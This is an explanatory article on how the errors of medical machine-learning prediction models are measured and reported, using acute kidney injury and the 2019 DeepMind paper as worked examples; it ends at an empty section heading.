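# How to report the errors of machine-learning models in medical prediction studies

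## What a medical prediction study does and how its errors are counted

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability of a health outcome. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to test further, whom to watch more closely and when to start treatment. The Framingham score estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of hip and other osteoporotic fractures. According to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), researchers publish thousands of models a year, and at least 731 studies of covid-19 models appeared in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

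All of these models make mistakes. Some patients with a low estimated risk fall ill, and some with a high one stay well. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Tomašev and colleagues described a model that predicted acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It predicted 55.8% of episodes and gave two false alerts for every true one. Whether such figures are good enough for a hospital depends on exactly what the researchers counted, which a reader can learn only from the paper.

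A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates whether the patient will develop one later. Developers of a prognostic model must therefore set a prediction horizon, which is the period after a prediction within which the event must occur for a positive prediction to count as correct. If the horizon is 48 hours, an alert three days before kidney failure counts as a false positive.

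### From old records to the ward

Researchers begin with past patients whose outcomes they already know. Each patient's record holds predictors, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and an outcome label (event or no event), which researchers will use to score predictions. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its estimates match the labels in the training data as closely as possible. Regression, the older approach, usually produces an equation short enough to print, but machine-learning methods such as deep learning typically do not. Collins and colleagues note that readers sometimes cannot even tell which predictors a model uses.

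A flexible model can do very well on its training patients by fitting their quirks, so a fair test uses different patients. Collins and colleagues call these patients' records evaluation data. No participant may appear in both the training and evaluation data, and the evaluation patients should resemble those for whom doctors will use the model. The evaluation data must also be kept out of choosing between candidate models and tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control the learning process. A team can easily mix the two sets by accident if it splits its records by admission instead of by person, because someone admitted three times can then appear in both.

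Internal validation tests a model on the same population that supplied the training data. The team may hold back a share of the patients, rotate which share it holds back (cross-validation), or refit the model on random resamples (bootstrapping). External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. The word "validation" is ambiguous because machine-learning papers also use it for the data used to tune a model's settings. Collins and colleagues prefer "evaluation", and they add that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A test shows how a model performed on certain patients at a certain time, which leaves open how it would perform at another hospital.

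In clinical use, the program runs on live records. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the University of Chicago. Laboratory results and vital signs flow to a scoring program, which writes a risk score for acute kidney injury back into the patient's electronic record. Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the estimated probability at or above which the model raises an alert or a doctor should act. The Chicago team set its cutoff at a score of 0.01, partly to find patients at increased risk and partly to make it easier to enrol enough of them in a trial. A different team with the same model could have chosen another threshold.

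### Acute kidney injury

The kidneys filter waste out of the blood, including creatinine, which comes from muscle. When they filter less creatinine, its level in the blood rises. Acute kidney injury (AKI) is common and dangerous. *The global epidemiology of acute kidney injury* (Cerda, Kashani and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 154 studies in which 21.6% of adults in hospital had AKI and 23.9% of those with AKI died. More than half of patients in intensive care have it. Survivors have a higher risk of chronic kidney disease.

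Estimates of how often AKI occurs once ran from 1% to 66%, largely because researchers defined it differently. In 2012 the expert group Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) published the definition that most studies now use. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* gives the criteria in full. A patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

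- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL (26.5 μmol/L) within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times its baseline within 7 days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least 6 hours.

If a patient's usual creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL, a rise to at least 1.3 within two days counts as AKI. A slower rise counts if it reaches 1.5 within a week. KDIGO also grades severity, placing each patient in the highest stage for which they meet any criterion.

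| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours | Below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 6 to 12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | At least 3 times baseline, or a rise to 4.0 mg/dL or more, or the start of dialysis or a similar treatment | Below 0.3 mL/kg per hour for 24 hours or more, or none for 12 hours |

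This definition may soon change. KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page describes a draft guideline, the first major update since 2012, that adds structural biomarkers, so the definition would cover signs of kidney damage as well as lost function. KDIGO released the proposed wording for comment, and it includes "abnormalities of kidney function or structure" arising within up to 7 days. KDIGO still called the guideline "forthcoming" in its notice of a conference session on 22 October 2026.

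Lee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, point out that early acute kidney injury (AKI) causes few or no symptoms, and that creatinine may not rise significantly until 48 hours after the injury. A doctor who waits for the blood test to show the injury therefore acts late. With a day or two of warning, the doctor could stop drugs that harm the kidneys, correct the patient's fluids and check the blood more often.

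There is decent evidence that preventive care can reduce acute kidney injury (AKI). The BigpAK-2 trial, reported in *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury* (Zarbock, Ostermann and colleagues, 2025), tested such care in high-risk patients after major surgery at 34 European hospitals. AKI developed in 14.4% of the patients who received it and 22.3% of the comparison group, according to BJS Academy's 2026 digest of the same title. This is about one case fewer for every 13 patients treated. But the trial team identified high-risk patients using clinical risk factors and a urine test, not a prediction model.

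Results with computer alerts are weaker. A 2017 review that Lee and colleagues cite found that electronic AKI alerts reduced neither deaths nor dialysis, though those alerts fired only after creatinine had changed. Churpek and colleagues tested an earlier intervention. They randomised 180 patients who had a raised machine-learning score but no creatinine-based AKI, and sent a kidney specialist to half of them within hours. The peak change in creatinine was no smaller in that half. It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to this result, because ward teams followed the early advice less often than advice from ordinary consultations, and the trial was large enough to detect only an average difference of 0.35 mg/dL or more, which is larger than the rise that defines AKI. Still, a correct prediction helps a patient only if someone can act on it usefully, and none of the measures below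 shows whether anyone can.

### One table, four kinds of result

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop acute kidney injury (AKI) within 48 hours. A model makes one prediction for each patient and raises an alert for 150 of them.

| | AKI within 48 hours | No AKI within 48 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
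| **No alert** | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

False positives are the false alerts and false negatives are the missed cases. Four percentages follow, and they differ in what one divides by.

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of events that the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of non-events that the model leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). Both are calculated down a column, while the predictive values are calculated along a row. The positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of alerts that are followed by the event (60 of 150, or 40%). The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the event (810 of 850, or about 95%).

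Sensitivity and PPV have the same 60 patients on top, which may be why people confuse them. A hospital director who wants to know how many AKI cases would slip past the system needs sensitivity, and the answer is 40 in every 100. A nurse whose screen has just lit up needs PPV, because what matters at that moment is whether this alert is real, and the odds are 60 to 90 against. Neither number can be worked out from the other. Suppose the hospital raised the threshold until only 20 patients triggered an alert, 18 of them correctly. PPV would jump to 90% and sensitivity would collapse to 18%. Or suppose it flagged everybody: sensitivity would be a perfect 100% and PPV a useless 10%. So a paper that gives one figure without the other has told the reader very little. (PPV also moves with prevalence, the share of patients who have the event, even where sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.)

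The other figures can also make a model look better than it is. A negative predictive value of 95% is only five percentage points higher than the share of these patients who would have stayed well anyway, which is 90%. Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 87% here, lower than the 90% that a program would score if it never raised an alert.

Every cell of the table depends on what counts as the event. Of the 180 patients in the trial by Churpek and colleagues, all of whom had a raised score, 70 (39%) developed AKI of any stage within seven days, but only 29 (16%) reached stage 2 or 3. The trial enrolled a small part of the 3,929 patients with raised scores, so neither percentage is the model's PPV across the hospital, but the difference suggests how much the definition can affect the results.

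### Measures that do not depend on one alert rule

The table describes a model at a single threshold. Researchers also assess discrimination, which is how well the model's estimates separate patients with the event from patients without it across all thresholds. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the event whom the model wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a random patient with the event a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking.

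The AUPRC is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity. It ignores true negatives, so the 810 patients who stayed well without an alert do not raise it. A model that ranks patients at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.10 in the imaginary hospital and would be 0.50 in an intensive care unit where half the patients develop AKI. An AUPRC of 0.40 would therefore be respectable in the hospital but worse than chance in the intensive care unit.

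Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability a model produces leaves its AUROC unchanged, although a patient whose risk was correctly estimated at 40% now gets an estimate of 20%. The change worsens the model's calibration, which is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimate of 20% go on to have the event. Collins and colleagues recommend checking calibration with a graph of estimated against observed values and a smooth curve through the individual data.

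Net benefit accounts for the harm of false alerts. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative harm, all divided by the number of patients. The weight depends on the risk threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% in effect accepts nine false alerts for one true case, so each false alert counts as one ninth of a true positive. If the imaginary hospital used that threshold, its net benefit would be (60 − 90/9) / 1,000, or 0.05, the same as finding 50 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. Flagging every patient would give (100 − 900/9) / 1,000, which is zero.

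### What a reporting guideline is for

A reader can do these calculations only if the paper gives the counts, the threshold, the horizon and the definition of the event, and many papers leave some of these out. A reporting guideline is an agreed checklist of what a paper must disclose. Collins and colleagues present TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item guideline for prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Its steering group drafted 65 candidate items. Panelists recruited from groups including researchers, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients then rated each item from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion".

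A reporting guideline sets no minimum performance, so a model that misses four cases in five can comply with every item if the study reports those misses. Compliance also does not mean that the study was done well. Reviewers use separate tools, such as PROBAST+AI, to assess a prediction study's quality and its risk of bias, meaning the danger that its design or analysis distorted the results. For example, a team that tests a model on the same patients used to train it, and states this plainly, has reported a poor study properly. If the team leaves this out, a reviewer may never notice, and Collins and colleagues warn that a flaw hidden in this way could harm patients once a hospital uses the model.

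## Why no medical prediction model scores perfectly

A better model would avoid some of the errors in a prediction study. Many others would remain however good the model was, because a patient's record does not contain enough information to determine what will happen next, or because the recorded outcomes are unreliable. Missing some cases is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a model, and missing almost none is a reason to examine it more closely.

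### What a flawless model would still get wrong

Two patients can have the same age, creatinine level and drugs, yet only one develops acute kidney injury (AKI). The cause may be something nobody measured, such as an overnight drop in blood pressure, or something that happens after the prediction, such as an infection caught on the ward the next morning. A model that works from the record has to give both patients the same estimate, so whether it issues an alert for both or for neither, it will be wrong about one of them.

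The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any model could reach with a given set of inputs. A patient's true risk is the frequency of the event among all patients with the same inputs. A model would reach the Bayes error by predicting the event when this risk is above 50% and no event when it is below. If the true risk is *p*, that prediction is wrong with a probability of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, and the Bayes error is the average of this probability over all patients.

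Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model that gives the true risk of every one.

| True risk | Patients | Expected events | Expected non-events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 86 | 914 |

Nobody could improve on these estimates without new information. The hospital still has to decide which patients to flag, and it has only a few sensible options.

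| Patients flagged | Alerts | True positives | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 50% | 100 | 50 | 58% | 50% |
| Risk of 10% or more | 400 | 80 | 93% | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 86 | 100% | 8.6% |

No threshold gives both perfect sensitivity and perfect PPV. PPV cannot rise above 50%, because no patient has a higher risk than that, and catching the last six events means flagging another 600 people. The AUROC is not perfect either. There are 86 × 914 = 78,604 ways to pair a patient who has the event with one who does not. The model gives the patient with the event a higher estimate in 61,020 of these pairs and gives both patients the same estimate in 14,164. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (61,020 + 7,082) / 78,604, or about 0.87. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated; for example, half of the patients with an estimate of 50% have the event.

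The Bayes error in this hospital is 8.6%. Flagging the 100 patients at highest risk produces 50 false alerts and 36 missed cases, for a total of 86 errors. Flagging nobody also produces 86 errors, all missed cases. The lowest error rate is a poor clinical goal because it treats a missed injury and a needless blood test as equally bad. Flagging everyone with a risk of 10% or more produces 326 errors, but a doctor who would act at a risk of 5% should prefer it, because its net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0.063, compared with 0.047 for flagging only the 100.

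No algorithm can beat the Bayes error, but a new measurement can lower it. For example, a urine test might divide the 100 patients at 50% risk into 50 at 90% risk and 50 at 10% risk. The hospital would still expect 86 events, but it could now flag 50 patients with a PPV of 90%, and the Bayes error would fall to 4.6%. The AUROC would rise only from 0.87 to 0.88, so a study that reported only the AUROC would hide most of the gain. Even with the test, flagging only those 50 patients would miss 41 of the 86 events.

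Nobody knows the Bayes error for real patients, because each patient goes through the next 48 hours only once and no record shows their true risk. If a new model beats an old one on the same inputs and patients, the old one had room to improve, but ten teams failing to beat it doesn't prove that it has reached the limit, since they may all have made the same mistake. So nobody can say how many of the AKI episodes that the 2019 *Nature* model missed a better model could have predicted from the same inputs.

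### Mistakes in the answer key

The example assumes that the outcome labels are right. The editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) calls unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in the field. Specialists often disagree about the same scan, tissue sample or physical examination. Even laboratory results, which look objective, vary with how staff collect, handle and analyse the sample.

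Acute kidney injury (AKI) is defined by laboratory values rather than by expert vote, but its labels are still noisy. Creatinine lags behind the injury by hours to days, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues note in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026). An alert that correctly detects an injury on Monday therefore counts as false under a 48-hour horizon if creatinine does not cross the diagnostic threshold until Thursday. The threshold also gives different labels to patients who are medically almost identical. A rise in creatinine from 1.00 to 1.30 mg/dL in two days counts as AKI, but a rise to 1.29 does not, and a small measurement error in either blood sample could change the label.

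A small amount of label noise can substantially lower a model's measured performance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients truly have a kidney injury, but the records miss 10 of them and wrongly list 18 of the other 900 (2%) as injured. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 injured patients, but it would appear to make 28 errors, all due to mistakes in the records. Only 90 of its 100 alerts would match a recorded injury, so its measured PPV would be 90%. It would flag only 90 of the 108 recorded injuries, so its measured sensitivity would be 83%.

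Cabitza and colleagues describe the noise from single-expert labels and doubtful past diagnoses as irreducible. This is true for anyone who has to work with those labels, but the editorial also recommends ways to get better ones, such as combining several experts' judgments or using post-mortem diagnoses. For AKI, a team could repeat borderline creatinine tests. Changing the algorithm will not help much, and it may even teach the model to predict record-keeping habits. Patients who rarely have blood tests have fewer chances to have a high creatinine recorded, so a model can score well by rating them as low-risk.

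The prediction horizon creates errors in much the same way. With a 48-hour limit, an alert 50 hours before the injury counts as false, as some alerts in the 2019 *Nature* paper did. A model that predicts an injury in 50 hours gives no alert, so the case counts as missed if the injury occurs after 47 hours. More frequent measurements might make the predicted timing more accurate. A longer horizon would make the 50-hour alert correct, but it would create new borderline cases around its own limit, such as 72 hours.

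### When treatment changes the outcome

Doctors use predictions to prevent some of the predicted events, which can lower a model's measured performance even though the model is as good as before. The hospital described earlier had 150 alerts, 60 of them followed by AKI, and 40 missed cases. Suppose the staff now act on every alert and prevent 20 of the 60 injuries, close to the proportion that preventive care prevented in the BigpAK-2 trial. The alerts now include 40 true positives and 110 false positives. PPV drops from 40% to 27%, and sensitivity drops from 60% to 50% because the model flagged 40 of the 80 patients who still developed AKI.

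An ordinary accuracy study cannot distinguish alerts that prevented an injury from false alarms, because in both cases the patient had an alert and stayed well. Better modelling will not fix this and may make it worse, since a more useful model leads to more successful treatment and so to more predictions that don't come true. A randomised trial can at least show how many injuries the alerts prevented, by comparing patients treated with and without alerts.

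Treatment also affects the records the model learns from. If doctors at the hospital have always given prompt fluids to patients with low blood pressure, few of those patients will have developed AKI, and the model may rate low blood pressure as fairly safe. Its estimate is reasonable for patients who get the same prompt care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can go without that care. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify that such a prediction holds under the care that patients actually received.

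### Too few patients to learn from

Errors caused by limited data are the ones researchers have the best chance of removing. If only ten patients in the training data share a certain combination of age, drugs and past illness, and their true risk is 10%, the chance that none of them had the event is about one in three. A model that relied on these patients alone would then estimate their risk as zero. The chance that two or more had the event is about one in four, and the model would then estimate a risk of at least 20%. Fitting procedures reduce this problem by also using data from similar patients, and larger training sets reduce it too. Oettl, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, warn that very small samples make models prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data.

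A model can also fail because its form is too simple, for example if it adds up the effects of two drugs that are harmful only in combination. A more flexible method can correct this, but it usually needs data from more patients to do so reliably.

The evaluation data may also be too small, which makes the score less certain but does not make the model worse. With 86 events, a measured sensitivity of 58% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Cabitza and colleagues complain that many papers still report such figures to two or three decimal places without a confidence interval, and then rank models by the differences.

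### How well current systems do

AI has become much better at diagnosis, but its best results are still some way from perfect. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported new results for the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. The hard part of the test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the project, the researchers turned each published case into a step-by-step encounter. The person or program being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO does this with a simulated panel of clinical experts, which updates its working hypotheses as results arrive, as described in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*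 (2026).

MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The system did far better than the doctors but still got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. In some respects its task was easier than forecasting AKI, because the patient in each case already had the disease and the system could order another test when it had too little evidence. A model that forecasts AKI 48 hours ahead can use only what is in the record, and the kidney injury may not have begun.

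The figures are percentages of cases diagnosed correctly, so they are not comparable with a sensitivity or a PPV. The patients were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, without specialist teams. The test is therefore weak evidence of how patients would fare if a hospital used the system. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

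### Why a near-perfect score is suspicious

In the example of 1,000 patients, a model that gave every patient's true risk had an AUROC of 0.87. An AUROC of 0.99 would require the inputs to separate almost everyone who will have the event from almost everyone who will not. This is believable for some diagnostic tasks, since a scan may show a broken bone plainly, but much harder to believe for predicting an injury two days ahead. Oettl and colleagues advise readers to check any score close to 100% for data leakage and other problems with the method.

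Data leakage means that a model was trained or tested with information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. This easily happens by accident with hospital records. For instance, staff assign billing codes after discharge, so a table with one row per admission may list a code for kidney failure next to the blood results from the first morning. A model that uses this code to predict kidney failure will score very well on old records, because the code already records the outcome. It will lose this advantage on the ward, where nobody has entered the code yet.

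*A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* describes what looks like a case of leakage in ovarian cancer prediction. The researchers gave five standard models every numeric column in their dataset, and four of the models reached an AUROC of 0.9999 or higher. The researchers considered this implausible for such varied patients and attributed it to administrative information or information from after the outcome. When they used a protocol meant to exclude such information, the AUROC was about 0.70. Some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate inputs, because the protocol also limited the models to a panel of biomarkers, but a score of 1.0000 is hard to explain without leakage.

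Overlap between the training and evaluation patients also inflates scores, because the model can recognise a patient instead of the disease. *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, a study of lung cancer, gives a well-documented example. The researchers cut microscope images into small patches and divided the patches at random between training and test sets. They later found that 67 of the 478 patients were in both sets. When they retrained the model with each patient's patches in only one set, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.89.

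*Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* describes a model for predicting whether samples of human tumours would grow after transplantation into animals. The data often included several attempts from one tumour. When the attempts were divided at random between training and test data, the AUROC was about 0.69. When all attempts from the same tumour were kept on one side of the split, it was 0.55, not much better than guessing. The overlap therefore accounted for nearly everything the model seemed to have learned. The study concerns laboratory grafts and not patients' health, but it shows that overlap can inflate a score without making it look suspiciously high. Copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting it can create a similar overlap, since copies of one patient may land on both sides.

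Yang and colleagues describe a problem that remains after all these checks. When a doctor suspects that a patient is getting worse, the doctor orders tests, and the orders go into the record immediately. A model may then raise the patient's score because of the orders. The prediction may well be right, and it uses no information from the future, but the model has partly detected that the doctor is already worried. That is of little use if the hospital bought the model to warn doctors before they notice anything.

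These traces of clinical activity contain a surprising amount of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published results of models that used the full record. They also cite an evaluation of an early model from the records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.62 when the evaluators counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

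The doctors' suspicions may not account for the whole drop, because leaving out the later predictions also changes which patients remain and how many of them have sepsis. In a similar test, an updated version of the Epic model dropped only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the evaluators counted only predictions made before the first relevant order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. A model that uses test orders as inputs may therefore still work as an early warning, but researchers have to test it on the period before anyone acted. If the hospital only wants to rank patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, the orders are fair evidence.

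### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model may have no leakage, keep its good score after a hospital adopts it, and still make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The clinic decides to reserve it for those with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the clinic stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

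Consider a hypothetical group with 100 patients of each tumour type. While everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive for six months, and the model's AUROC for survival is 0.60. Under the new policy, the slow-tumour patients do as well as before, but only 20 of the fast-tumour patients survive. The 20 extra deaths make the model look better, raising its AUROC to 0.71, because it had predicted that fast-tumour patients would do badly.

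Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once its predictions guide treatment, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than under the old policy. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps every group and the clinic gives it only to patients with a good outlook, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well it discriminated beforehand. The proof doesn't establish how often such harm occurs in practice. But the situation is plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

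With AKI, the hospital would normally give extra care to high-risk patients. In the same simple setting, if that care helps everyone who gets it, the AUROC must fall after deployment. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might therefore withdraw a model that was preventing injuries, and the cancer clinic might keep a model that was causing deaths.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model is useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated on records from before deployment and remains so when doctors use it for treatment decisions, it has not changed the outcomes and is useless for those decisions. For example, if 30% of the patients with an estimate of 30% had the event before deployment, and 30% still do, then acting on the estimate has made no difference to them as a group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want researchers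 to judge a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

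## The 2019 acute kidney injury paper: what it reported and what it left open

In *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (2019), Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues tried to forecast acute kidney injury (AKI) early enough for doctors to treat it. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, did the work with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans.

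The paper has gaps even though it was carefully reported. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on a deep learning approach*, the statistician Franz Kiraly of University College London judged the paper's evaluation and reporting to be well above the standard of most AI research in leading journals. (Kiraly declared professional contact with one of the paper's authors.) But readers still have to work quite hard to find out what its best-known numbers mean.

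### Patients, records and model

The team used the records of 703,782 adults from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites. The records held blood tests, vital signs, prescriptions, past procedures, and details of how the hospital handled the patient, such as transfers between wards. According to Scientific American's *AI Can Predict Kidney Failure Days in Advance*, the data included more than 600,000 different indicators, of which the researchers identified about 4,000 as relevant. The model also received up to two years of history from before the admission.

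Most AKI models of the time made one prediction per patient, for example on admission or before an operation. The DeepMind team instead divided each hospital stay into six-hour blocks, and for each block the model estimated the chance of AKI within the next 48 hours. A five-day stay would produce about 20 estimates. This is closer to how a hospital would use such a model, since a patient's risk can change overnight.

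The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new data with numbers carried over from earlier steps, which serve as a running summary of the patient. The same creatinine level can therefore lead to a high estimate in a patient whose level was lower yesterday and a low estimate in one whose level is falling. *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury*, a review, reports that the best version had three layers of 200 units each. The network first condensed its inputs into 800 numbers, 400 for the measured values and 400 for whether each measurement was present. The team did not fill in missing values with estimates, so the network could use the absence of a test as information.

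Besides predicting the risk of AKI, the model produced a confidence assessment, listed the items in the record that mattered most to each prediction, and forecast the results of seven blood tests.

The team also tried gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Kahn (2019), in *DeepMind’s Latest A.I. Predicts Kidney Injuries 48 Hours in Advance*, reports that the trees detected 36% of AKI cases, against 55.8% for the network. Kiraly complained that the paper said too little about the simpler models, which makes it hard to judge whether the comparison was fair. Socha and Singh, in *Machine Learning Comes to Acute Kidney Injury*, mention a much simpler model, published the same month by another group, with a fairly similar AUROC. The two groups used different patients, so the similar AUROCs don't show which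 method is better.

### The main results

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 55.8% | Share of AKI episodes in hospital that the model predicted up to 48 hours ahead (sensitivity) |
| 90.2% | The same share among episodes that later led to dialysis |
| Two false alerts for each true one | One alert in three was correct (a PPV of 33%) |
| AUROC of 92.1% | How well the model ranked predictions by risk, across all thresholds |
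| AUPRC of 29.7% | Area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity |
| 2.7% | Share of hospital patients for whom the model would trigger an assessment each day |

The model can have an AUROC of 92.1% even though two out of three of its alerts are wrong, because AKI follows only a small share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, 200 of which precede an episode of AKI, and it raises 300 alerts, 100 of them correct. It leaves 9,600 of the 9,800 predictions not followed by AKI unflagged, a specificity of 98%, but its PPV is only 33%.

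The AUPRC of 29.7% is low for the same reason, and it should be compared with the prevalence, which is roughly what random guessing would score. Dinerstein (2019), in *Kidney Injury and Artificial Intelligence Still Not Ready for Prime Time*, puts the overall incidence of AKI among these patients at about 13%. The share of six-hourly predictions followed by AKI within 48 hours was probably much lower, because even a patient who develops AKI may spend much of the stay outside that window. The model's AUPRC is therefore at least twice, and likely several times, what guessing would achieve.

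The model ranked patients slightly better over shorter periods. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.934 for AKI within 24 hours, 0.921 within 48 and 0.914 within 72. These figures don't show how early the warnings came, because an episode that begins in two hours counts towards all three. The small differences between them are therefore not evidence that the model predicted AKI nearly as well three days ahead as one day ahead.

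The 55.8% depends partly on the threshold. Kahn notes that doctors could reduce the false alerts, but would then detect some injuries later and miss others. There is also a case for lowering the threshold to catch more episodes. In the editorial *Prediction of acute kidney injury using artificial intelligence*, Van Biesen, Vanmassenhove and Decruyenaere (2019), three doctors at Ghent University Hospital, call the model's performance "not that impressive" and argue that in a general hospital a missed AKI might be a bigger problem than alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms that are often wrong.

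DeepMind's announcement quoted the more flattering figure, 90.2%. This is the model's sensitivity for injuries that later led to dialysis. Nobody could have identified this group at the time of the prediction, because the need for dialysis became known only afterwards (within 90 days of the injury, according to Socha and Singh). The figure does not mean that 90% of alerts concerned patients who would need dialysis, or that the model could tell these patients from those with milder injuries. It also has little effect on the overall sensitivity if dialysis is rare. If one episode in 50 led to dialysis, the model's sensitivity for all the others would be 55.1%. Still, if a model misses 44% of episodes, it is better for most of the missed ones to be mild.

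### Episodes and alerts

The paper's sensitivity and PPV are based on different units. Tomašev and colleagues report sensitivity as a share of "all inpatient episodes", so each episode counts once. They report false alerts as a ratio to true alerts, and one patient can have many alerts. Dominic King, who led DeepMind's health products, told Scientific American that some false positives arose because the model "keeps predicting an increased risk" after an episode. His explanation makes sense only if each repeated positive prediction counts separately.

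Counting by prediction can give very different results from counting by episode or by patient. The model makes eight predictions in the 48 hours before an episode. Suppose only one of the eight is positive for one patient, and that one is enough for the episode to count as predicted, as the paper's wording implies. The sensitivity for that patient is then 100% by episode but 12.5% by prediction. Suppose a second patient never develops AKI but has a high score for a whole day, which produces four false alerts. Only one of the five alerts was correct, so the PPV over the two patients is 20%, although half of the patients with an alert developed AKI.

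The 55.8% and 33% therefore cannot go into a single table of true and false positives like the one for the imaginary hospital, where each patient had one prediction. There were two false alerts for every true one, but the ratio of patients flagged needlessly to patients flagged correctly could be higher or lower, depending on which group tends to have longer runs of alerts.

The daily figure of 2.7% is more useful to a hospital manager because it is a percentage of patients. In a hospital with 500 inpatients, staff would have 13 or 14 people to assess each day. Dinerstein points out that the cost depends on what the assessment involves. Closer monitoring is cheap, but many doctors would respond to an alert by calling in a kidney specialist, which costs more.

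Counting by episode also leaves out how much warning each patient got. Van Biesen and colleagues read the paper as showing that the model predicted only 20% of AKI cases more than 24 hours before onset. On that reading, out of every 100 episodes, the model predicted about 20 more than a day ahead, about 36 a day or less ahead, and missed 44. They think a day or less may be too late for effective treatment in most cases. That may be too pessimistic, because a doctor can stop a harmful drug in minutes, but "up to 48 hours" is the maximum warning and most patients would get much less.

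### Where the false alerts fell

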